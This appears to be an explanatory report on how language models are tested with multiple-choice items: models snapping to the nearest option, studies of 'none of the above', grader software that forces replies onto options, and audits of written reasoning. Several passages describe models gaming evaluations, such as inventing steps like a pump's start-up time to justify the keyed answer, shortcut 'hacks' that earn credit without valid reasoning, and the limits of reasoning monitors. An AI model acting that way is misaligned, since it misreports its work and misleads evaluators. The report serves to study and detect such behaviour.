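| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.0% | 5.3% | At least 36.7% |

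The last column subtracts the second figure from the first. The result is a minimum because the models may have reached some of their correct choices through faulty working. GPT-3.5 solved at least 190 of the 300 problems correctly but then didn't choose the only option consistent with its result. Song and colleagues write that models in this position often chose the number closest to their own answer, but they don't say how often.

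GPT-4o, by contrast, chose "something else" on more problems than it solved, so at least 5% of its points came from faulty working. As expected from the pump item, it earned points for wrong answers that matched none of the listed options.

#### What the 29% and 14% count

Song and colleagues also report that Gemma mishandled "something else" in about 29% of its incorrect outputs and Llama 3 8B in about 14%, with the models recalculating repeatedly to reach a listed number. An output counted as incorrect if the choice, the working or both were wrong. These figures come from a different version of the test, in which "something else" was correct on only 60 of the 300 problems.

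Gemma chose wrongly on 137 problems in that version, so 29% is at least 40 outputs, or 13% of the total. For Llama, which chose wrongly on 100, the same calculation gives at least 14 outputs, or about 5%. The paper classifies these cases as correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice, so in most of them the model abandoned a correct answer. Recalculating until a number matches an option is closer to rationalised snapping than to taking the nearest option.

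Snapping to the correct option was much rarer. Only about 1% of Gemma's incorrect outputs, three at most, had a slightly wrong result followed by the correct option. The close distractors probably helped keep it rare, since a result that is off by more than 2.5% toward one of them is nearer to it than to the correct answer.

#### The same failure without numbers

The researchers ran the same test on 300 short stories about people moving between rooms. The options were places such as "kitchen" and "garden", so no option was closer than the others to the model's answer. When the correct option was always "something else", GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 37.7% of the stories but chose that option on only 10.7%. Llama 3 8B reasoned correctly on 48.0% and chose it on 21.0%.

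GPT-3.5 therefore chose another option or none in at least 72% of the stories it reasoned through correctly, compared with at least 79% of such word problems. For Llama, the figures are 56% and 75%. Most of the failure therefore also occurs in the stories, where snapping is impossible. These models seem to have avoided "something else" in general, and on the word problems they often chose the nearest number instead.

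### Making the option correct only some of the time

If "none of the above" is always correct, a model can get full marks by always choosing it. To prevent this, Raman and colleagues put it in place of the correct option in 1/*k* of the questions, where *k* is the number of options, and in place of a random wrong option in the rest. They worded it "No other option is correct" because they shuffled the options.

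When "none of the above" is one of four options and is correct on a quarter of the questions, a model that always chooses it scores 25%, the same as chance. A model that never chooses it and guesses among the other three options also scores 25%, because it is right on a third of the remaining 75% of questions. A model that can solve every question but never chooses "none of the above" scores 75%. On this mix, the averages that Tam and colleagues found would give a score of about 59%, compared with 73.8% on the original questions.

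The design also lets a tester measure precision and recall for the "none" option. Precision is the share of a model's "none" choices that were right. Recall is the share of questions with no other correct option on which the model chose "none". DeepSeek R1 (70B), a smaller model trained on the outputs of the full R1, had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.58, so it missed 42% of the questions on which "none" was correct. When another option was correct, it wrongly chose "none" 6% of the time.

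Raman and colleagues conclude that the model chooses "none" selectively, when its reasoning leads to no other option, and that most reasoning models do the same. The three DeepSeek models they tested fit this description fairly well. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, does not fit it, with a precision of 0.21 and a recall of 0.36.

The missed 42% also shouldn't all be counted as snapping. If R1 made a mistake that matched a distractor, it had a listed answer and no reason to choose "none". The figures don't separate those cases from correct answers that the model abandoned. They also imply that "none" was correct on about 37% of the questions, not 25%. Benchmarks with only two or three options could account for some of the excess. At a true rate of 25%, the same behaviour would give a precision of about 0.76.

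Models can also favour the "none" option. When Raman and colleagues hid the question and showed only the options, reasoning models chose "none" 55.8% of the time and other models 30.1%, although it was correct 25% of the time. In their written reasoning, the reasoning models often treated the task as a trick question to which "none" was a likely answer. A model that does this would score higher on any test in which "none" is always correct, including those by Wang and colleagues and Tam and colleagues.

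### Newer models and medical questions

Models still differ widely in the newest results. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (September 2026) pools the options from several questions about one passage into a single list, and the model picks an answer to each question from that list. The researchers deleted two of every five correct answers and told the models that they could reply "none". Seven of the eight models with downloadable weights still chose an option for 87% to 100% of the questions whose correct answer had been deleted. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model tested, chose one for 17% of them.

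Adding a printed "none of these" option to ordinary multiple-choice versions of the same questions reduced these false answers to between 10% and 56%. But ten of the 11 models also rejected more questions whose correct answer was listed. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for instance, went from rejecting 14% of them to 27%. The researchers turned the models' reasoning off or set it to the minimum, so the rates may be higher than in normal use.

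Reading questions seldom involve calculation, so Kim and Jung's mathematics items are better evidence about snapping in recent models. GPT-5-mini made forced choices on them at a rate far below GPT-3.5's failure rate on the word problems, but the two tests differ in too many ways to compare directly.

Models also pick "none of the above" less often when the other options look plausible. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested decision models, which assign a probability to each choice on a list. When all the listed choices came from unrelated questions, the models picked "none of the above" 93% to 100% of the time. With the original wrong options, the rate was 79% to 88% on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, but 7% to 37% on European human rights cases.

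*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in 100 medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer in 68 of them. A test that skips this check could mark a reasonable answer wrong, because many medical questions ask for the best available step, and the second-best step may be acceptable once the best is gone.

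On the 68 questions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini's from 95.6% to 79.4% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 80.9% to 42.6%. The reasoning models' accuracy fell least, but DeepSeek-R1's drop equals six questions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 19 percentage points. In the 2026 pooling test, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 54% of the medical questions whose correct answer was missing, and nine smaller models that can read images answered 96% to 100%.

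### Why else might scores fall?

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well after the substitution, so a lower score suggests that it was matching patterns from its training data. A model that has memorised "reassurance" as the answer to a question does lose its cue when that option is removed. But in an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues, cited by Tam and colleagues, students' average scores also fell, from 61.4% to 41.8%, when "none of the above" was correct. Those students are unlikely to have memorised the test. A tester who suspects memorisation could reword the correct option instead of removing it, which takes away the familiar text but leaves the answer available.

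The substitution also makes the task harder for a reason unrelated to memory. On an ordinary item, a test-taker who recognises the correct option can ignore the others, and one who is unsure can compare them. They must either know the answer independently or reject every option to choose "none" with confidence. Research on human exams also describes the opposite problem, where students rule out the listed options and choose "none" without knowing the right answer. The format can therefore understate or overstate what a person knows.

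The explanation with the most direct support is that models tend to avoid unusual options. Changing "something else" to "none of the above" raised GPT-3.5's score on Song and colleagues' word problems from 16.7% to 32.3% without changing the calculation. Such options are also rare in the tests that models encounter, and Tam and colleagues found one in only 2.5% of MMLU questions. They compare models that choose a listed answer when none is correct to eyewitnesses, who tend to pick somebody from a police line-up even when the culprit isn't there.

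Training can reduce this reluctance. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions with "none of the above", rewarding correct replies over incorrect ones. The model's score rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. Its score on ordinary questions barely changed. The model had learned partly to recognise when "none" applied and partly just to choose it more often.

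To tell snapping apart from these other causes, a tester needs to know which wrong option the model chose. Suppose a model computes 18 litres and the options are 8, 12, 27 and "none". If it is only reluctant to choose "none", it could pick any of the three numbers, but if it is snapping, it should pick 12, the nearest. None of these studies reports how often the chosen number was the nearest one.

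## When grading software forces the match

A model can decline to pick an option and still receive a letter, because the grading software picks one for it. Suppose the options are 8, 12, 18 and 27 litres, the key is C (18 litres), and the model that misread the pump's rate as 1.7 ends its reply with "20.4 litres; not among the options". The model hasn't snapped to a listed option, but its openly reported answer is wrong, so a fair grader would give it zero. Its actual score depends on how the software turns replies into letters.

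| Rule for a reply without a letter | Letter recorded | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only a set answer phrase | None | 0 |
| Take the option with the most similar spelling | D, 27 litres | 0 |
| Ask a second model for the closest option | C, 18 litres | 1 |
| Draw a letter at random | Any of the four | 0.25 on average |
| Let the second model return "none" | None | 0 |

### Searching for a phrase

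Graders usually start by searching the reply for a pattern. *Min-k Sampling* (2026), a paper on how models choose their next word, tells the model to end with "The answer is (X)" and searches for that phrase. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how much the wording of a prompt affects scores, reads only the option inside an answer tag. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.evals.answer_parsing* lists equivalents of "Answer:" in more than a dozen languages. The pump reply contains none of these markers, so a strict search finds no letter and the model gets zero.

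Looser patterns find more answers, including some that the model never gave. *CBVLM* (2025), a method for classifying medical images, looks for an option letter followed by a closing bracket. If the model in the pump example had added "(the nearest is C)" to its reply, this search would find "C)" and the software would mark the reply correct.

*Don't Blink* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, grades replies by searching for a letter and then for the text of an option, taking whichever option appears latest in the reply. The short pump reply contains none of the four numbers. But if the model also shows its working, "1.7 × 12 = 20.4 litres", the software finds the 12, which is the number of minutes in the question, and records option B.

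### The most similar spelling

*MathVista* (2023) is a benchmark of mathematical problems with pictures. GPT-4 first extracts a short answer from the tested model's long reply, which it did correctly for more than 99.5% of 200 examples. If the extracted text isn't an option letter, the benchmark's published code picks the option with the smallest edit distance from it, meaning the fewest single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. The code sets no limit on this distance, so it converts every extracted text to an option, even if it matches none of them.

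Turning "20.4" into "27" takes three edits, which are replacing the 0 with a 7 and deleting the decimal point and the 4. Each of the other options takes four, so the software records 27 litres, although 18 is numerically closer. The model still gets zero, but anyone studying its errors would think it had applied the rate twice. The rule can also misgrade a correct answer written as a word. "Eighteen" is eight edits away from all four options, and the code settles ties by taking the first, so it records the answer as option A.

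Edit distance works better for words, and the *MathVista* paper describes its multiple-choice questions as having textual answers. Edit distance correctly matches the reply "polynomial function" to the option "polynomial". *Technical report on Conversational Question Answering* (2019) describes a system that did similar matching, for example when it extracted "walked" and the options were "walk" and "ride". The system compared word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning, and it also always returned an option.

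The edit-distance code is still public. In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the benchmark's repository as last changed in November 2024. Researchers can use the benchmark without its grader. *Don't Blink* scores the same questions with its own rules and, if its other rules don't find a match, checks whether the response is exactly equal to the correct answer.

### A second model told to choose

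In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) had language models write short Python programs so that a computer could do the arithmetic. One of their tests was AQuA, a set of algebra word problems with five options each. After running the program, they prompted the model again "to output the closest option". The extra step made sense because a program might return 2.05 hours when the options are times of day.

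In the released code for prompting without worked solutions, the model that writes the program sees the answer options only if the question contains the word "following". For most questions, it writes the program without them, and a separate step forces the resulting answer onto an option.

The prompt for that step contains six worked examples. In three, the computed value is an option in another form, such as 5040 for 7!. In the other three, it equals no option:

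- **A bent wire.** A wire forms a rectangle of 27 by 17 cm, and the question asks for the side of a square made from the same wire. The perimeter is 88 cm, so the side is 22 cm. The program's value, 21.42, is the side of a square with the same *area*, which is the wrong method. The example maps it to 22.
- **Bike numbers.** The question, which is badly worded, asks how many numbers consist of two letters and two digits. If the letters must differ, there are 26 × 25 × 100 = 65,000. The program's value, 67,600, allows repeated letters. The example maps it to 65,000.
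- **A selling price.** A company needs to charge at least $234.29 per component to guarantee a certain profit. The example picks $230, the nearest option, which falls short of that profit. The lowest option that reaches it is $240.

The first two examples show the second model how to turn a faulty calculation into the right option, and in the third, closeness takes priority over the question's requirements. All three values are within 5% of the chosen option, so a tester who allows that much error would count them as matches. But the prompt sets no limit and includes no example where the right reply is "none". For the pump item, the second model would receive 20.4 without the first model's remark that it wasn't listed. The closest option is C, so the first model would earn the point.

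With worked examples in the prompt, the method scored 54.1% on AQuA, compared with 45.3% when the same model reasoned in writing. Chen and colleagues don't report how many answers needed the closest-option step to match, so its share of the improvement is unknown. The comparison may still be fair, because a model that reasons in writing and sees the options can choose the closest one itself.

TIGER-AI-Lab's *Program of Thoughts* repository (2022) last changed in May 2024. The instruction to find the closest option also appears in *Generate Python for Intermediate Steps*, a documentation page for Instructor, a library that gets structured output from language models. That version uses GPT-4o. Not everyone who tests on AQuA follows this method. *Min-k Sampling*, for example, recently used a phrase search for the same questions.

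### A random letter

A grader can also pick a letter at random when its searches fail. If 8% of the replies to a four-option test yield no letter, a quarter of the random picks will be correct on average, which adds 2 points to the score. With ten options, the gain is 0.8 points. On a test of 1,000 four-option items, the gain typically varies by about 0.4 points in either direction by chance, and averaging over many repeated draws removes this variation.

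Replacing unreadable answers with random letters can make the usual chance correction more accurate, because the correction assumes that the model answered every item. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 four-option items, guesses blindly at 32 and gives no readable letter on eight. It should get 68 right, which the correction turns into 57.3%, less than the 60% it solved. Random letters for the other eight raise the expected score to 70, which the correction turns into 60%. But the tester can get the same result without random draws by using Frary's penalty version of the formula, which ignores blanks: 68 − 24/3 = 60.

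A nearest-match rule has no fixed average gain like this. It could add anything from zero to eight points when applied to the same eight replies in a hundred. If six of the eight contain values between 15 and 22.5 litres on items like the pump problem, it adds six. If the errors are mostly large, it can add less than a random draw. If only 9% of the errors are close to the key, as with GPT-5.5's failures on the atmospheric science problems, and the options are spaced like the pump item's, the rule would add about 0.7 points.

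Repeating the grading doesn't average out points gained from nearest-option matching, because the rule matches the same value to the same option every time. The rule may also affect far more than 8% of the replies. The pipeline that Chen and colleagues used matches every computed value to the closest option, so any wrong value could be matched to the correct letter.

### How often extraction agrees with people

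In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) compared automatic extraction with human judgement. They ran eight small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on a corrected version of MMLU and sampled 1,000 replies. Four people read the replies and recorded either a letter or "[No valid answer]", which they used when a model refused, went off topic, ran out of space, put the wrong letter beside an option's text or contradicted itself.

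The researchers tested three approaches. The first tried 18 search patterns in order. The second compared the probabilities that the model gave to each option letter as its next word after "Answer:", instead of reading a written reply. The third used xFinder, a pair of language models trained to extract answers. This table shows their agreement with the human labels as Cohen's kappa, multiplied by 100.

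| Method | No format instruction | Told to reason in steps | Told to use a fixed format | Shown example answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Letter probabilities | 74.7 | Not applicable | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 500 million parameters | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another person | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

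People still agreed with one another when the models reasoned at length, but the software did much worse. This matters for calculation problems, where long replies are normal. Another fault of comparing letter probabilities is that it always returns one of the listed letters, even when the model would have written that no option fits.

When xFinder's results differed from people's judgments, it had usually returned a letter where they saw no valid answer. In one case, a model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then wrote "Answer: B. Africa". To test this weakness, Molfese and colleagues used another model to change the final answers in existing replies so that they contradicted the reasoning. They checked the results by hand and kept 1,000. The larger xFinder model flagged 1.9% of them as invalid and the smaller one 0.6%. On another 1,000 replies whose reasoning supported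 several answers at once, the larger model flagged 10.9% and the smaller one 0.9%.

Whether the extractor was wrong about the figurines is debatable. The model did submit B, so the extractor recorded the right letter for a tester who wants to know what the model submitted. The contradiction inflates a score only if the final letter matches the answer key, as it can in silent snapping. An extractor that doesn't detect open contradictions is unlikely to detect a value that supports none of the options.

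xFinder also sometimes answered the question itself. The researchers wrote three kinds of ambiguous reply that endorsed no single option, so the extractor should have returned "[No valid answer]" every time. For one kind, the larger xFinder model assigned a letter to 58.9% of the replies on the corrected MMLU, and 68.2% of those letters were correct. A test that used it would therefore give a point to about 40% of replies with no answer in them, compared with 25% for a random letter. The smaller model assigned a letter to 96.9% of another kind, but only 23.1% of those were correct, so it did no better than chance. The researchers designed these replies to provoke the fault, and ordinary replies should cause it less often.

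### Classifiers that can return "none"

In *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026) tested cheaper software for the same job. They included "[None]" as a possible result for replies with no identifiable choice or more than one. People labelled about 2,000 replies to a personality questionnaire, ARC's school science questions and MMLU-Pro.

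Their simplest classifier splits each option into words and numbers and checks which of these occur in the reply. It picks the option with the largest share of its parts present, or returns "[None]" if options tie or nothing matches. If the four pump options read "8 litres", "12 litres" and so on, the reply "20.4 litres; not among the options" contains half of each option, the word "litres". All four tie, and the classifier correctly returns "[None]". But like the text search in *Don't Blink*, it would probably choose 12 litres if the reply included "1.7 × 12".

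In the main comparison, this simple rule was more accurate than all four neural classifiers.

| | Questionnaire | ARC | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that people labelled "[None]" | 10% | 3% | 22% |
| Accuracy of the simple rule | 96% | 90% | 74% |
| Best accuracy among the four neural classifiers | 90% | 88% | 65% |

In a second experiment, the researchers rebuilt one of the neural classifiers on other small language models. One version matched the simple rule's 96% on the questionnaire but scored only 60% on ARC and 59% on MMLU-Pro.

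Three of the four classifiers in the main comparison were supposed to return "[None]" when their probabilities were spread too evenly across the options. The researchers chose the cut-off that gave the best accuracy on each test set. On ARC and MMLU-Pro, that cut-off was at or near the maximum, and these classifiers never returned "[None]". On MMLU-Pro, they therefore assigned an option to all of the 22% of replies that had no valid choice. On ARC, the same fault could lower their accuracy by only three percentage points, so a tester who looked at overall accuracy might not notice it.

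Stroligo and colleagues used "[None]" when a model rejected the options, but also when it paraphrased an answer without giving a label, or gave a reply such as "4. very often" when "very often" was option 5. People marked 36% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies to MMLU-Pro as "[None]", but that figure doesn't measure how often its answer was missing from the list.

The questionnaire and ARC prompts told the models that if no option was correct, they should choose the one "closest to being correct". Under that instruction, the pump model would itself have to submit C, so it would get the undeserved point even with a perfect extractor.

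### When a strict grader rejects a correct answer

Suppose a model solves the pump item and ends with "The pump delivers 18 litres". The answer is correct, but a grader that requires a letter gives it zero. Chen and colleagues released a script for testing GPT-4 on AQuA that accepts an answer only if the last line contains the correct letter followed by a closing bracket, so when C is correct, it accepts "The answer is C)" but rejects "The answer is C."

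Molfese and colleagues conclude that grading with search patterns or letter probabilities often underestimates what models can do. Telling the model to use a fixed format makes its answer easier to find but can make the answer worse. When xFinder extracted the answers to science and mathematics questions, the models scored 2.5 percentage points higher without a format instruction. These models were small, and larger ones may be better at reasoning while following a format.

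If the software must choose between a letter and a zero, a tester who relaxes the rules to rescue "18 litres" may also turn "20.4 litres" into C. A separate "no valid option" outcome avoids this trade-off. The grader can accept a correct answer in any wording and still has somewhere to put a reply that matches nothing. Several recent graders include one:

- *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024), a study of university courses, has GPT-3.5 extract the choice and return "None" if the answer isn't in the options list.
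- *VISTA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models read text in images, counts a reply as invalid if it can't reliably be mapped to an option. Its extractor may not solve the question or fill in a missing answer.
- *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of video questions, tells a second model to choose the option closest in meaning, or "none" if there is no reasonable match.

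The last of these instructions doesn't specify how close a number must be to count as a match. Different models may give different answers on whether 18 is a reasonable match for 20.4, so a tester with numerical options should add a tolerance. The results for xFinder and the neural classifiers also show that software can have a "none" outcome but hardly ever return it. To check for this, a tester needs hand-labelled replies that include plenty of unmatched answers.

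The tester should also report how often replies have no valid option, as *CBVLM* does for replies it can't read. If a model gets 68 of 100 items right and eight replies have no valid option, its score is 68%, but better extraction could raise it to as much as 76%. A reader who sees only 68%, or 70% after the grader picks random options for those eight, can't tell how much of the result depends on the grader.

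Recording why each reply had no valid option helps identify the fix. A longer output limit can fix replies that stop halfway, and a better extractor can handle correct answers that lack a letter. "Not among the options" may mean the item itself is defective, as when someone changes the pump's rate to 1.6 litres a minute but doesn't update the options. A grader that converted a correct "19.2 litres" to C would hide the defect in the item.

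## Finding forced answers in a model's responses

A tester who has a model's written working can check it for snapping without rerunning the test. The audit below combines methods that several research groups have published separately, and none of those groups has tested the combination.

1. Find the last value that the model computed before giving its letter.
2. Convert that value and the options to the same units, and allow for rounding.
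3. Compare the value with every option, using a stated tolerance.
4. Flag the response if the value matches none of them.
5. Check whether the letter in each flagged response belongs to the nearest option.
6. Count how many of the flagged responses the test marked correct.

Step 1 is the hardest to automate, because a long reply can contain dozens of numbers. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), a study of small reasoning models that bid in auctions, uses a program that splits the working at each mention of an option and takes the last result in each passage. A second program searches the working for the option's true value. Where both programs found a number, they agreed for 86% to 95% of the options.

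When snapping is rare, misreading even 10% of the values can make the audit flag more good responses than snapped ones. Suppose a model solves 900 of 1,000 items properly and snaps on 50. If the program misreads 90 of the 900 and none of those numbers matches an option, the audit flags 90 good responses and at most 50 snapped ones. Step 5 helps because, if the misread numbers have nothing to do with the chosen letters, only about a quarter of the 90 will be nearest to the chosen option.

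For step 2, a tester can adapt a prompt from *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities*. The prompt has a second model convert the numbers in the working and the options to scientific notation in the same units. It also includes an instruction to always pick an option, which the tester would have to remove first.

Rounding can also affect whether an answer matches. Raman and colleagues' published answer-checking code turns a whole number such as 18 into 18.0 before counting decimal places. It therefore checks whole-number answers to one decimal place, so 18 doesn't match a reference value of 18.3.

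### Five responses to the pump item

The options are again 8, 12, 18 and 27 litres, the key is C (18 litres), and the tolerance is 5%. All five responses are invented.

| | Working | Last value | Letter | Flagged? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 12 = 18 | 18 | C | No | Correct solution |
| 2 | 1.7 × 12 = 20.4 | 20.4 | C | Yes | Snapped to the key |
| 3 | 2 × 12 = 24 | 24 | D | Yes | Snapped to a distractor |
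| 4 | 1.5 × 12 = 18; a tank with 10% to spare would hold 19.8 | 19.8 | C | Yes | False alarm |
| 5 | 1.7 × 12 = 20.4; allowing 1.4 minutes to start, 1.7 × 10.6 = 18.02 | 18.02 | C | No | Miss |

The audit flags three responses. In all three, the model chose the option nearest to the extracted value, and the test marked two of them, responses 2 and 4, correct. The audit therefore counts two undeserved points. This total is right, but the model earned those points in responses 2 and 5. The audit wrongly flagged response 4 and missed response 5, and because these errors cancel out in the total, the audit would look accurate to anyone who didn't read the responses.

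Taking the first complete answer instead of the last would fix both errors. But it would also flag a response in which the model computed 20.4, reread the question, found its mistake and correctly got 18. A tester could run both versions and read the responses where their results differ.

The tester should also report how many responses contained no readable value. If only 400 of 1,000 responses contained one and the tester flagged 20 of those, the rate of possible problems is 5% of the responses checked, not 2% of all responses.

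### Comparing runs with and without the options

If a response doesn't show the model's working, a tester can compare the value the model gives when the options are hidden with the letter it gives when they are visible. If it answers 20.4 without the options but chooses C when none of them is 20.4, it may have picked the nearest option. The nearest-option count by Raman and colleagues is a check of this kind.

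The model may reason differently in the two runs, which weakens the comparison, so the tester should repeat the run without options to see how stable the error is. If the model gets 20.4 in nine out of ten of these runs, it is less likely to have read the rate correctly by chance in the run with options, although seeing the options could still have prompted it to reread the question.

The evidence is better when the same wrong value appears in the model's working on the run with options, as Ran and colleagues found in some atmospheric science responses. The tester then knows both what the model computed in that run and which letter it submitted.

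A tester can also link the value to the letter by keeping both in one conversation. In one format that Raman and colleagues tested, the model answered the question without options, then saw the options and had to name a letter immediately. After a correct open answer, models still chose a wrong letter at reported rates ranging from 0.8% for Llama-3-8B to 67.5% for Qwen2.5-32B. Those errors can't be snapping, because a correct answer matches the key. A tester who uses this format therefore needs to separate snapping from failure to find the right letter.

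For answers in words, a tester could combine two prompts from *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, the matching prompt and one that extracts the letter from an ordinary multiple-choice reply.

### Judging how a model reached a correct answer

An audit of numbers can't tell whether the working supports the answer. Ren and colleagues tried to judge this for difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They call a correct solution a hack if it replaces an essential step with a shortcut that experts in the field wouldn't accept. Their definition comes down to three tests:

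- The shortcut replaces a step that the problem is meant to test, not an incidental one.
- It avoids the skill being tested, rather than using that skill in an unusual way.
- The reasoning shows only that the answer fits some of the conditions, without establishing that it is right.

In one example, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it fitted, and stopped. This didn't show that thallium sulfate was the right answer, because the model never calculated the metal content of two other salts, 87% and 77%, which would have ruled them out. A solution to a similar problem showed that its answer was right by deriving an equation from the data, testing iron, and using the same equation to exclude the alternatives.

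To test whether software could make such judgements, the researchers had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions, with one expert per solution. The experts did not know the results of an earlier automatic check. The final judge was a panel of three language models, which were given the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. No model judged its own solutions.

The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the solutions, but a judge that called every solution clean would have agreed on about 65%. The panel found 61.2% of the hacks that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions.

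#### How common were the shortcuts?

The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Among the answers to the two harder groups that earned credit, the flagged share varied widely between models:

| Model | Correct answers | Share of correct answers flagged | Correct and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
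| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 gave the most correct answers, but Kimi-K3 gave the most answers that were both correct and unflagged. Some models failed to respond to many of the problems, so close comparisons are uncertain.

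Ren and colleagues treat all their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed more hacks than it falsely reported in the labelled sample, where 35% of the solutions were hacks. But with the same error rates, the panel would overcount whenever the true rate was below about 30%, because it would have more clean solutions to flag by mistake. The 2.2% rate on easy problems shows that the panel wrongly flags far fewer solutions there, so its error rates evidently change with the material. The figures for individual models could therefore be too high or too low.

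The researchers also used a correction that a snapping audit could copy. Experts check a sample of flagged solutions and a sample of unflagged ones, and the estimated true rate is

*cf* + *m*(1 − *f*)

Here *f* is the share of solutions that the software flags, *c* is the share of those flags that the experts confirm, and *m* is the share of unflagged solutions in which they find a hack. An early version of the judge flagged about 13% of the physics solutions from three models. With *c* at 53.6% and *m* at 16.7%, the estimated share of solutions that contain a hack rises to about 22%.

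Suppose a snapping audit flags 6% of responses. Reviewers read a sample of the flagged and unflagged responses, and find snapping in 60% of the flagged ones and 2% of the unflagged ones. The estimated overall rate is 0.60 × 6% + 0.02 × 94%, or about 5.5%. Reading only flagged responses would give an estimate of 3.6%, because more than a third of the estimated snapping is in unflagged responses.

#### Which shortcuts resemble snapping?

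Ren and colleagues have no category for snapping, because they don't count eliminating listed options as hacking. The closest category is answer guessing, in which a model proposes a plausible answer and checks only that it fits the conditions. It made up 25% of the mathematics hacks, 12% of the physics hacks and 60% of the chemistry hacks. Those shares are rough, because an early version of the judge chose the same category as the expert for fewer than half of the hacks that both identified.

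A closer match is one of the judge's detailed rules, under which a failed check still counts against a solution if the model dismisses it with a remark such as "the discrepancy is likely rounding". A model does the same thing when it computes 20.4, compares it with the option 18 and blames rounding.

The residual category includes replacing the problem with a simpler one, for instance by dropping a stated condition. Rationalised snapping also changes the problem, but by adding something, such as the pump's start-up time.

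Checking individual steps for errors is a poor substitute for this kind of judgement. When Ren and colleagues ran an automatic step checker on correct solutions, it found an error in 53% of the honest ones and no error in 15% of the hacks. An honest solution can contain a slip that doesn't affect the result, and a search through candidate answers can avoid the reasoning the problem is meant to test without making any errors.

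Defective problems can also mislead a judge. The experts found that about 3% of the sampled items were defective. Two of these had caused false alarms, because the model's suspicious steps were a response to an impossible problem. An audit for snapping can raise the same kind of false alarm when the correct answer isn't among the options.

### What written reasoning reveals

Both the audit and the panel rely on the written reasoning to show how the model chose its answer. Balepur and colleagues read 180 replies to school science items from three reasoning models that saw only the options. They sorted the models' strategies into five kinds: recalling facts about the options, eliminating false ones, noticing patterns among them, guessing the missing question, and using shallow cues. They found few cases in which the reasoning didn't support the answer. A second researcher independently labelled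 20 of the replies and agreed on 93%.

Guessing the question was often effective. When a model tried this and chose correctly, its guess had the same meaning as the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. The written reasoning therefore gives some information about why an attempt succeeded.

The researchers also read replies to the same items with the question visible. The model still made shallow remarks about the options, but usually after it had solved the item. For example, in a question about a turtle's speed, it noted that some options were too fast. Searching for phrases such as "too high" or "closest" would flag some of these harmless checks, which is a reason to compare the numbers as well.

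Three checks tested whether the reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model really chose:

- **Stability.** Most models kept the answer they had given without reasoning far more often than chance would predict.
- **Consistency.** GPT-5 could tell which option a model had picked from its reasoning more than 90% of the time.
- **Planted changes.** The researchers altered the options of 42 items that the models had answered correctly, for instance by duplicating the correct option or making it false. The models always either switched their answer or mentioned the change.

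Balepur and colleagues call the reasoning "soft evidence" and say they can't guarantee that it is faithful. Passing the first two checks is little evidence that a model didn't snap. The fifth pump response, for example, would easily pass the consistency check because its invented start-up time leads to C. The third check is more demanding, but it tests whether a model mentions an odd option, not whether it states that its own value is missing from the list. Even for a single model, no failures in 42 items is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

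### What an audit can miss

An audit can't check a reply that contains only a letter. Some providers return only a summary of a reasoning model's working, which can also hide a forced answer. If the model computed 20.4 but the summary includes only the multiplication of rate by time and the choice of 18 litres, a tester can't see the mismatch. When a summary omits the computed value, the tester should count the response as unchecked, because that value may have matched none of the options.

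Rationalised snapping can go undetected even when the full working is available, because the last value in the working matches an option. A reader could look for quantities that aren't in the question, such as the 1.4 minutes in response 5. This check won't catch a model that changes its reading of the question or switches to another plausible formula, and it could wrongly flag solutions to problems that require outside constants.

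Wang (2026), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, describes a method that doesn't rely on a model disclosing a shortcut in its written reasoning. The method measures how much of its reasoning a model needs to earn the reward. A model that takes a shortcut, such as using a leaked answer, can often earn it after a small part of its reasoning, while a model that has to solve the problem needs more. In mathematics, the method performed more than 65% better than a 72-billion-parameter model that monitored the written reasoning.

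Ordinary snapping might not stand out on this measure, because the model still has to work through a calculation to get 20.4. The method seems more promising for rationalised snapping. A tester could stop the fifth pump response just after 20.4 and ask for a letter. If the model already answers C, the start-up time probably didn't determine its choice. The tester would still need to compare this with honest solutions, since a model that has solved a problem may also write a check that doesn't change its answer.

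### Why a wrong option may not show the mistake

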